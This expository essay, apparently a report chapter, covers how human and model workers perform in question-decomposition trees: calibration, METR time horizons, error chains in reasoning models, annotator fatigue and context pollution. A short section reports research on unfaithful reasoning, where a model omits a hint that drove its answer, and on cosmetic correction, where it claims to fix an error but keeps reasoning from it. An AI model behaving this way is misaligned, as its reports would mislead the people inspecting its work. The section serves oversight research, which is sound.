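In a mixed tree, a human parent may have to judge a model's answer from its wording alone. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) found that models rarely hedged in ordinary prose unless told to. People show more of their uncertainty when they talk. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, quotes Oppenheimer's examples of a furrowed brow and a slow reply. A human parent in a tree doesn't see those cues from human children either, so a written confidence figure matters for both.

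*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people read its answers. In the study, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal probabilities. For the three models tested, those probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The estimates of people who read the models' normal explanations had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information about which answers to doubt did not reach them.

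Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, as they should. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Readers' own answers did not improve, because readers lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A parent in a tree is better placed because it can send a doubtful question to another worker.

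However, showing people a model's raw confidence can do harm. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. Seeing the answer alone raised accuracy by about 6 points and overconfidence by 4.2. Seeing the model's stated confidence as well did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it raised overconfidence by 7.6 points instead of 4.2. The harm was greatest when the model's confidence was only 80–90%. Overconfidence then rose by 16 points among people who saw the stated confidence and by 13 among those who saw only the answer, and neither group became more accurate. A designer could use software to recalibrate the stated confidence first, so that the parent sees 54% where GPT-4o wrote 90%, and knows to ask again.

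## How much reasoning fits inside one node

A parent who doubts a subanswer can ask again and give the child longer to think. A common assumption is that a person uses the extra time better, because people reason more deeply at each node while models compensate with speed and numbers. Depth here means the number of steps a worker completes before answering, where each step relies on the one before. Designers limit depth in minutes for people and usually in tokens for models.

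### Ten minutes with a stranger's notes

Between September and November 2018, Ought used a relay game to test how much people could do in ten-minute turns. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The player wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this before took over. The relay ended when someone found an answer that the website accepted.

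The 103 volunteer programmers began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours would be enough for at least 32.

The true gap is probably smaller. Fifteen of the 40 problems had chains of five players or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes of work. One of the failures missed the right answer by about a hundred-millionth. Ought ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and its players were new to the game. With practice, they might have found better ways to split problems and hand them over. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on such problems than people working alone.

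In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. One line of their code wrongly recorded a number's first digit as absent, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

One player later described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. On a few problems, they spent the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when they had a specific job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which required no understanding of the wider problem.

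A little arithmetic shows how much the reading costs. If a player needs *h* minutes to catch up, a problem that takes one person an hour takes a relay

60 / (10 − *h*) turns

If each player spends two minutes reading, the task takes about eight turns. At eight minutes it takes 30 turns, or five hours, and at ten minutes no number of players can finish it. In the relay, the reading time *h* also tended to grow as the notes piled up.

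A decomposition tree keeps *h* small by giving each worker a self-contained question, whereas relay players inherited everything. The relay is therefore weak evidence about tasks that split cleanly and better evidence about tasks that don't, such as finding a bug in code that many people have written. People can reason deeply about such problems, but they do it by keeping the problem in mind for an hour or more, which a ten-minute node doesn't allow.

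### What a reasoning model does before it answers

An ordinary language model starts its answer straight away. It does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a one-word answer gets very little. A reasoning model writes out its working first, and each new token depends on everything it has written so far, so it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. Developers usually train these models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

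Suppose a child node has to work out how many cells of 2,000 cubic micrometres would fill a frog of 60 cubic millimetres. A model that replies with only a number has to reach 30 million without writing any intermediate steps. A reasoning model can write that a cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, multiply by 60, divide by 2,000, and check the result. An ordinary model can do much the same if the prompt asks for step-by-step working, but a reasoning model does it unprompted and usually at greater length.

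The length of reasoning that fits inside one node has grown quickly. According to a July 2025 statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's o1 thought for seconds, while a new model that worked on International Mathematical Olympiad problems thought for hours.

### How long a task models can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the best-known measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. METR, the non-profit that publishes it, evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model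 works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, already longer than Ought's estimate for one person on the slowest relay problems. By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with new tasks, some of them much longer or more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

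These tasks resemble nodes in that they are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people who attempt them have no background in the project. METR treats this lack of background as a limitation, because an employee who knew the project would be faster. But a node worker has no background either, so the comparison with people is fairer for work in a decomposition tree than for ordinary office work.

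METR also doesn't count a task as long if it is only many short tasks added together. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example of a task that takes hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The 41 players failed at this kind of work. A current model with the tools to run code could probably do such work within one node, although it might also remember published solutions to old Project Euler problems.

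For a tree, though, a 50% success rate is low, since ten independent subanswers at that rate would all be right only about once in a thousand tries. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, but not a 99% one, which would require many more tasks and very short ones. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest.

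Critics also doubt that the results carry over to other work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. It adds that most of the tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers train their models to do. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. This partly answers the concern about the small number of tasks, but adding more tasks of the same kinds doesn't show whether the results carry over to other work.

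Data from inside a company suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, completed real research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these figures, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was a few hours in October, less than a tenth of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like this that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

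The dispute matters a great deal for forecasting when models will replace researchers, but less for a ten-minute node, because even the lower figures are for tasks more than ten times as long.

### Where ten minutes still favours people

People no longer have a reliable advantage on a problem just because it is unfamiliar, even though a model can't rely on examples from its training. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on such problems, using new puzzle environments whose rules they have to discover. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. Its overall score was 99.9% with supporting software that other developers could not use, but only 62.7% with the neutral software that allows comparison between models. A designer who only sends a model a prompt may therefore get much weaker performance than the 99.9%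 score suggests.

People seem more likely to outperform models at judgement. METR's November tests included having models score philosophical arguments, which is close to the work in the film-review tree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

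That result doesn't mean people reason more deeply. A worker may recognize a weak argument within a minute from experience that she couldn't explain step by step. The result also concerns philosophical arguments, so we can't infer from it how well she would do with a handful of quotes from a review.

The claim that people reason more deeply per node is out of date for self-contained problems with checkable answers. On those, a good reasoning model can probably complete more dependent steps in ten minutes than a person can. People may still be the better workers when the hard part is deciding how much a consideration matters, even if that takes little reasoning. Neither has an advantage when the task needs background that nobody has written down.

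### Early mistakes that spread

The longer the reasoning, the more steps a mistake can affect. Suppose the model working on the frog writes that a cubic millimetre contains a million cubic micrometres, not a billion. It then multiplies and divides correctly, and gets 30,000 cells instead of 30 million. If it checks the division, it will find nothing wrong, and the answer will stay wrong until the conversion is corrected.

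In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced such chains in open reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. They had a stronger model mark the errors in the written reasoning, and a model score how likely each earlier error was to have caused each later one. The errors formed trees, each starting from a single mistake.

The researchers then corrected errors by hand at different points. New errors appeared much more slowly after they corrected the original mistake, even if it had already spread, but correcting only a later error left the original mistake to cause more.

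Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the model would make the correction itself. Reasoning models often finish one solution and then try others before they answer. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, during either its first solution or a later one, with a message that an early step was wrong. Sometimes the model fixed the error, and sometimes it only changed the wording and continued to reason from the mistake.

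| When the message arrived | Real correction | Cosmetic correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During a later solution | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

A parent that spots an early mistake in a child's long reasoning should therefore start a fresh call with the correct fact in the question. Telling the child to fix the mistake and continue is unlikely to work once the child has moved past its first solution.

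The error counts may be unreliable because models did the marking. On AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained about seven trees with about seven marked errors each. Despite nearly 50 marked errors per solution, the model got 61% of the problems right, so many of these errors must have been harmless, later repaired, or not errors at all. Applying a weakest-link rule to every line of such reasoning would mean rejecting almost every solution, including the correct ones.

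### Reasoning past a right answer

In all five models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the extra solutions changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, on both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Excluding cases in which both the first solution and the later ones were right, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one 13% to 21% of the time, and a wrong answer into a right one only 1% to 7% of the time. When the first solution was wrong, later ones corrected it in at most about 8% of cases.

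The net loss can still be small, because the cases set aside include most of the right answers. Qwen3-32B scored 69% on AIME 2025 and, by a rough calculation, would have scored about 71% if it had stopped at its first solution. The model attempted each of the 30 problems three times, so the difference is about two answers in 90.

On easy questions the main cost is length. Jiang and colleagues built a method that steers a model away from likely errors and stops it once several prompts for an early answer agree. The table shows its effect on Qwen3-8B, for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for the harder contest:

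| Questions | Tokens per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, normal reasoning | 1,573 | 94.1% |
| GSM8K, shortened reasoning | 465 | 95.0% |
| AIME 2025, normal reasoning | 12,490 | 61.1% |
| AIME 2025, shortened reasoning | 6,203 | 63.3% |

The model evidently did not need most of its reasoning on the school problems. The gain in accuracy on the contest is again only about two answers in 90. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. Another method Jiang and colleagues tested shortened the same model's reasoning on AIME 2025 by about a quarter but lowered its score to 58.9%.

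More reasoning can also hurt performance on non-mathematical tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected more true premises when it reasoned about them, and some reasoning models abstain less often on bad questions than the ordinary models they came from. A designer should therefore set the length of reasoning separately for each kind of node. A child that searches a paragraph for the word "placebo" needs very little reasoning, while one that compares two statistical methods may need a lot.

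### Reasons that leave out the real one

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model can write a sensible argument for a conclusion it reached another way. Suppose the parent in the migraine tree asks what placebo the trial used and adds "I think it was a white tablet". The child agrees because of the hint, but writes that the drug was a white tablet and that placebos normally look like the drug. Both statements are true, so an inspector who checks them will find no error and will not learn that the answer came from the parent.

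Researchers look for such omissions by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it, but models sometimes leave it out. A related problem is cosmetic correction, in which a model writes that it has fixed a mistake and then continues as if it had not.

People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices, often without realising it. But a designer can test a model more easily, because she can rerun the node without the hint, whereas a person who has read the hint can't forget it. In a large tree, she could rerun a sample of nodes this way to see how often a hint changes an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

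Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. It may contain an argument that is sound regardless of how the model reached its answer, or a doubt that the final answer leaves out. But an inspector who finds no mention of a hint can't conclude that the hint had no effect.

### Can anyone still check the node?

Decomposition is supposed to make each step small enough for someone to inspect. Qwen3-8B's normal reasoning on an AIME problem runs to about 9,400 words, assuming four tokens make roughly three words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 40 minutes to read it, and longer to follow the mathematics. The reasoning on a school problem would take about five minutes to read, or a minute and a half in the shortened version.

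An easy node can therefore remain checkable if the designer keeps its reasoning short. Putting all the work of a hard problem back in one node avoids the relay's handovers, but that node may contain as many steps as a small tree, without separate subquestions and subanswers that someone could check one at a time.

This matters less when someone can check the answer without the reasoning. Project Euler confirms a number immediately, and a sentence from the methods section may settle whether a trial had a placebo. Proofs are harder to check. According to the statement Willison quotes, Olympiad proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, whereas an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The parent can't look up whether a reviewer takes a film seriously, so it has to rely on the argument.

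For nodes like these, the designer can split the question further until each call needs little reasoning. That brings back the problem of passing on context, and some problems don't split well. She can also let the model reason at length and then return a short argument with supporting quotes, which another worker checks without reading the rest. Faithfulness then matters less, because the second worker judges whether the argument is good, not how the model found it.

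But nobody then inspects the process that produced the argument, which was the kind of supervision Reppert and colleagues wanted. The short version may also omit the passage that would have changed the checker's mind, such as one showing that a quote is sarcastic. A second model with access to the full text could search for such passages and return them as rebuttals.

The table shows how reasoning training changes a model's error profile. The accuracy and abstention figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues' two pairs of related models. The confidence figures are for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy questions. All these models are old, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

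| Part of the error profile | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 22–25% | 19–20% | Measured |
| Bad questions answered anyway | 29–34% | 54–57% | Measured |
| Overstated confidence | 10 points | 3 points | Measured |
| Wrong first solutions that later ones repair | Rarely applies, since the model usually gives one solution | About 1–8% | After: measured by Jiang and colleagues; before: inferred |
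| Spread of an early mistake | Limited in a short answer | Produces further errors until someone corrects it | After: measured by Jiang and colleagues; before: inferred |
| Errors shared between copies | Common | Probably still common, since copies can start from the same misconception | Inferred |
| Ease of detecting an error | Low if the model returns only an answer | Higher if the reasoning is short and faithful; low if it is too long to read or omits what drove the answer | Inferred |

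## What carries over from one node to the next

Isolation controls what a worker reads at each node, but a person still remembers earlier nodes. After twenty nodes, she may be tired, has a quicker routine, and has probably settled on what certain words in the questions mean. A fresh call to a language model uses the same weights at the five-hundredth node as at the first, so the model doesn't tire, but it also doesn't learn from earlier nodes.

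People normally carry information from one node to another, because a tree usually has more nodes than workers. In Ought's tree, 22 people completed 195 assignments, an average of about nine each.

### Do people tire?

The largest test of this, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), used about nine million image annotations from Amazon's task marketplace to follow people who did the same kind of task for weeks or months. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which takes five to seven hours. Other workers voted on whether each description or question was correct, and the researchers scored each checker by how often that checker agreed with the majority.

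| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, and individual workers typically ended about three points above or below where they began. They also weren't just doing the minimum needed to get paid. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers rejected some people's work if their accuracy fell below 96% and other people's only if it fell below 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, including the one whose members knew that 70% was enough.

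Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score, 200 responded to the strict threshold by leaving once they fell below it. The table may therefore leave out people who were getting worse and quit before their hundredth task. The work was also simple and voluntary, and anyone who felt tired could stop for the day. The study measured each worker's progress from first task to last, often over many sittings, so a dip at the end of every evening would hardly show.

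Performance does decline when people can't stop working. Hata and colleagues cite US Air Force research in which airmen's thinking and physical condition kept getting worse during long mandatory shifts. They cite the same research as evidence that fatigue does not build up much over longer periods, which would explain why the workers in their own study stayed steady over months. They also cite findings that motivation affects fatigue more than total hours do, and that people misjudge how much rest they need.

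Some people's accuracy drops much sooner. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images in one session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then slipped and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

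People tire less in short, voluntary work that they can leave when they like than in compulsory shifts. A designer who hires contractors for eight hours a day should expect some decline, and can reduce its effect by varying the order of the nodes from worker to worker. If every worker goes through the tree branch by branch in the same order, the answers they give when tired will all be in the last branch, and a vote among those workers won't help much. An inspector who checks only the first few nodes would also miss those answers.

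Early work still predicts later work well. Hata and colleagues used a worker's average accuracy on her first five question-writing tasks to predict her accuracy on the last tenth of her work. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when they assumed that every worker was average. But each task asked for 14 questions with answers, so the first five tasks included about 70 small pieces of work. A designer would learn much less from nine assignments in one of Ought's trees.

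### What practice changes

With practice, Hata and colleagues' workers went from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 to check one answer, but did not become noticeably more accurate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelling the sentiment of tweets went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine. They spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. A designer who rejects subanswers just because a worker has sped up would probably discard a lot of good work.

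Workers' answers also become more alike with practice. The three people labelling tweets gave longer and longer runs of the same label. The share of distinct word pairs in the image descriptions fell slightly over time, from 82.4% to 78.4%. About 7% of the workers who wrote descriptions, and 2% of those who wrote questions, reused sentences that fit almost any image.

Those sentences were true, so an accuracy check would pass them. The equivalent in the film-review tree would be a worker who answers every question about the reviewer's attitude with "He has mixed feelings". That answer is hard to call wrong at any one node. A parent who receives only one of her answers won't notice the habit, though someone who reads them all together will spot it at once.

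### Private conventions

Someone who answers many similar questions has to decide where to draw lines. Suppose workers in the film-review tree have to judge several subclaims that the reviewer "approves" of something. One worker requires outright praise, and another accepts a favourable tone. Each is consistent across her own nodes, which helps a parent who compares subclaims judged by the same person. If each subclaim went to a different worker, the parent might mistake a difference between the workers for a difference in the reviewer's attitude.

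Researchers have found such habits in people's annotations. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), people highlighted paraphrases in news interviews. A check of 42 annotations that ten of them made found that nearly all were plausible, but that some people tended to highlight more words than others or to prefer exact matches in wording.

Conventions can also carry information between nodes that should be isolated. Suppose a worker reads several quotes from a reviewer at one node and concludes that he never gushes. At a later node she sees only his phrase "a competent portrayal", which most people would read as faint praise. She reads it as high praise and puts the chance that he approves at 85%.

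She may well be right, and a colleague who had seen only that phrase might have said 40%. But an inspector who reads the second node won't find anything in it to support 85%, and a replacement worker couldn't reproduce her estimate. If she had misjudged the reviewer at the first node, her mistake would affect the second even though the tree doesn't connect them. By contrast, anyone could read the handover notes in Ought's relay game.

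A person's conventions are also less stable than they feel. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators mark the examples they found annoying, and slipped in 80 items they had already labelled. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. The second annotator marked 5.6% of items from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standard seems to have changed between sittings.

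The previous item can shift a judgement too. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found this in three datasets, where a low-quality item sometimes raised the next score and sometimes lowered it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) also found that judgements depended on the order in which people saw the items. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they felt more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

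A worker in a tree may give a moderate argument 75% after a run of terrible ones and 60% after a run of good ones. If every worker sees the nodes in the same order, they may all make this error in the same direction. Giving each worker a different random order, as the Estonian project did, turns much of the shared error into disagreement between workers, which a vote or an average can reduce.

A designer can prevent most carry-over by giving each person only one node per tree, but would then need far more people. Putting the conventions in writing takes fewer people. If "approves" needs a definition, the parent can add it to every subquestion that uses the word, where an inspector can read it.

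### A fresh call or a shared conversation

A model call is stateless if nothing from earlier calls affects it. Running each node as a stateless call removes order effects between nodes, but it also means that a correction at one node doesn't carry over to the next. A person who learns that "recent" means the last five years will remember it at later nodes, but a model run this way needs the definition in every prompt.

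A model's answers are not independent even when it keeps no memory between calls. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) ran every trial in a separate session so that earlier trials could not affect later ones, but still warns against treating ten runs of the same prompt as ten independent observations. The same weights are used at every node, rather like a fixed convention, and they can produce the same mistake at many nodes.

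Many systems that look stateless carry text from one call to the next. A program may send several subquestions in one conversation to save money, or a chat service may add notes from earlier sessions to the prompt. The model can then repeat patterns from its earlier answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call this context pollution. In one real conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. When the model could see its earlier answer, it copied a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was left out of the prompt.

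Huang and colleagues tested four models on real conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the whole conversation, and sometimes better. Deleting everything before the latest message made the responses much worse, although 36.4% of the messages made sense alone. People in a chat assume that the model remembers what they said, whereas a parent in a tree is supposed to write subquestions that need no history. Fresh calls should therefore reduce response quality less in a tree than in a chat, as long as the parent writes subquestions that way.

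### Errors that stay in the context

A shared context does more harm when it contains mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs almost no thought. A model received a list assigning a whole number to each of 100 common words. In each turn it received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without reasoning first, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so early mistakes carried into later totals don't fully explain the fall.

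The conversation was also getting longer, which can itself lower accuracy. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers, then tested the model on turn 100. The model did worse when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length hardly affected them, but they too got worse as the errors increased.

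One explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of bad arithmetic most likely continues with more bad arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually improve with practice, but the researchers did not test any people.

Reasoning models may be largely immune to their earlier mistakes. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even after a history in which every answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. That may be because their training had rewarded correct answers, or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns before each new one. Asking models to check their previous totals worked less well. It helped some Gemma models at first but filled up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic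 mistakes while checking.

Adding up numbers is very different from judging evidence, but the effect may also appear in richer tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts by AI agents and estimated that something similar had happened in 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It put wrong answers to hard science questions into the context of seven open-weight models, and found that when the models answered wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer they had been shown. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

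Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give a simple formula for how such errors might build up. Suppose that a model has probability q of failing at a step when nothing has gone wrong before it, and that every earlier failure stays in the context and adds to the risk. The probability of failing at step t is then roughly

q_t ≈ q + c(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_(t−1))

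where c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later ones. Going from one step to the next adds c × q_t, which is the same as multiplying by 1 + c, so

q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

If q is 1% and c is 0.1, the model has a 2.4% chance of failing at step 10 and a 6.1% chance at step 20. By step 50 the formula gives more than 100%. Liu and colleagues say it holds only while the probabilities stay below one, and that they did not fit q or c to any data. It also assumes that all steps are equally hard and that old errors never lose their influence. So it is useful for illustrating how the chance of failure grows, but it can't predict how long a real conversation will last.

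If each node runs in a fresh call, its context contains no earlier errors, so the sum in the formula is zero and the node starts again at q. For the Qwen3 reasoning models, c was apparently close to zero, so isolating nodes from earlier errors may help less with similar models.

### Clearing the context

A model told to start again within the same conversation can still be affected by what came earlier. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) pressed small models to accept wrong answers and then gave them this kind of reset. After the reset, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, still got 84.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean context wrong on one benchmark, and 78.8% on another. Larger models may recover better, but a new call avoids the problem by leaving out the earlier conversation.

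According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), earlier work found that models make more errors when they retry a task with the failed attempt in view than when they start with a clean context, but clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of the failure. The parent can put the correct fact in the question for the new call, as it can after an early mistake in a child's reasoning.

A clean context also doesn't undo what a worker has already done. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) concerns agents whose mistakes have effects outside the conversation. If a child saves a wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet, wiping the child's history removes the only record of where the figure came from, and the next worker will find the figure and use it. A tree in which workers only read and answer doesn't have this problem.

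Decomposition clears the context automatically. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) describe a model that can pause its work, call itself on a subquestion in an isolated context, and receive only the final answer, without the intermediate text. They prove that this lets a model do extremely long computations while keeping very little text in context. Beyond the input, the text needed at any moment grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps roughly doubles it.

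The proof covers only how much text a model needs to have in view, not mistakes. The tree may also have to be very deep and repeat a lot of work. Still, Yang and colleagues trained models to work this way on logic puzzles and four-by-four Go, and found better accuracy on long problems. Discarding the child's text should also limit self-conditioning, because the parent never sees mistakes the child has corrected. If the child's final answer is wrong, though, the mistake enters the parent's context as if it were a finding.

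The parent might lose something by not seeing the child's reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 57.2% of the time when they saw only the answer to the first, and 58.3% when they also saw the reasoning. The small difference suggests that the reasoning adds little, though neither the reasoning nor the answer should have mattered for an unrelated problem. Without any context from the first problem, the models scored only 36.2%, but the instructions also differed, so it isn't clear what caused the gap.

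In a real tree the subquestions are related, and a correct answer can leave out an assumption that the parent needs.

### Two meanings of "recent"

Suppose the parent in the migraine tree wants to know what share of recent trials found that the drug works. He asks one child "How many recent trials found that the drug relieves migraine?" and another "How many recent trials found no benefit?" "Recent" could mean the past year or the past five years. Suppose also that three trials in the past year found relief and one didn't, while over the full five years eight found relief and 12 didn't.

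The parent adds the two numbers to get the total, and works out the share that found relief:

| First child's reading | Second child's reading | What the parent calculates |
|---|---|---|
| One year | One year | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Five years | Five years | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| One year | Five years | 3 of 15, or 20% |
| Five years | One year | 8 of 9, or 89% |

The first two results are defensible. The last two are wrong under either reading and fall outside the range between the correct answers. Both children counted correctly and the parent's arithmetic is right, so an inspector who checks each node separately will find no error.

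If one person answers both questions, she will probably use the same meaning of "recent" for both, and the parent gets 75% or 40%. He won't know which period she chose, but the figure will be true of some period. Two people are more likely to choose different periods, especially if "recent" means different things in their fields.

Two fresh calls to one model may well choose the same meaning, but differences in how the two questions are worded could lead them to choose different ones. If the second call could see the first one's answer, it would probably follow it, but it could also repeat any mistake in it. Nobody seems to have measured how often siblings in real trees disagree about meaning in this way.

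The simplest remedy is for the parent to write "published in the past five years" in both questions. He can only do that if he notices that "recent" is ambiguous, and people often miss ambiguity in their own words. He can also ask each child to state any assumption along with the number. This adds only a few words to each answer. If the children reply "three, counting trials from the past year" and "12, counting trials from the past five years", the parent can see at once that he shouldn't add the two numbers.

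This works only if the parent still has the question it asked. In the basic version of Yang and colleagues' model, the parent keeps the answer but not the subquestion, so it might be left with a bare "12". They also describe a variant that keeps the question. The parent would then have its question about "recent" trials, but the child would still have to return the period it used along with the answer.

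## Splitting a task and merging the results

The parent who asked about "recent" trials made his mistake while splitting the question. Mistakes at this stage are serious because all the work below depends on the split. Suppose the root question is whether doctors should prescribe the new migraine drug, and the parent asks only how well it works and what it costs. If the drug also damages the liver, both children can answer correctly and the root answer may still be wrong, because nobody was asked to look for side effects.

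The worker who merges the subanswers can do as much damage, since she can turn a set of correct answers into a wrong one.

### A crowd that plans its own work

Turkomatic, a research system from the early 2010s, left both jobs to paid strangers. A requester described a large task in ordinary words, and workers on Amazon's marketplace planned it as well as carrying it out. The system repeated a loop called price-divide-solve:

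1. Price: a worker judges whether the task is small enough to do for the pay on offer.
2. Divide: if it is too large, a worker breaks it into subtasks, and each subtask goes back to the first step.
3. Solve: if it is small enough, a worker does it.
4. Verify: other workers check the division or the solution.
5. Merge: once every subtask has a solution, a worker combines them into a solution for the parent task.

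Turkomatic tested how well people split tasks and merge results, but its workers could see the plan around their own subtask, so it did not test how well people do this without that context.

Without supervision, the crowd only partly succeeded. Some runs never ended. Workers were unsure how small a task should be, and some wrote subtasks that restated the parent. Nobody took some of the other tasks on the marketplace. The results improved substantially when the requester watched the plan develop and corrected it.

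Restated subtasks can keep a run going forever. Suppose every division produces three subtasks and workers judge a share *d* of all tasks too large to do in one go. Each task then leads to 3*d* new ones on average. If 3*d* is less than 1, the tree ends after an average of 1/(1 − 3*d*) tasks, counting the root. If 3*d* is more than 1, the tree may keep growing.

| Share of tasks judged too large | Average number of tasks | Chance that the run never ends |
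|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | No limit | 18% |
| 50% | No limit | 38% |

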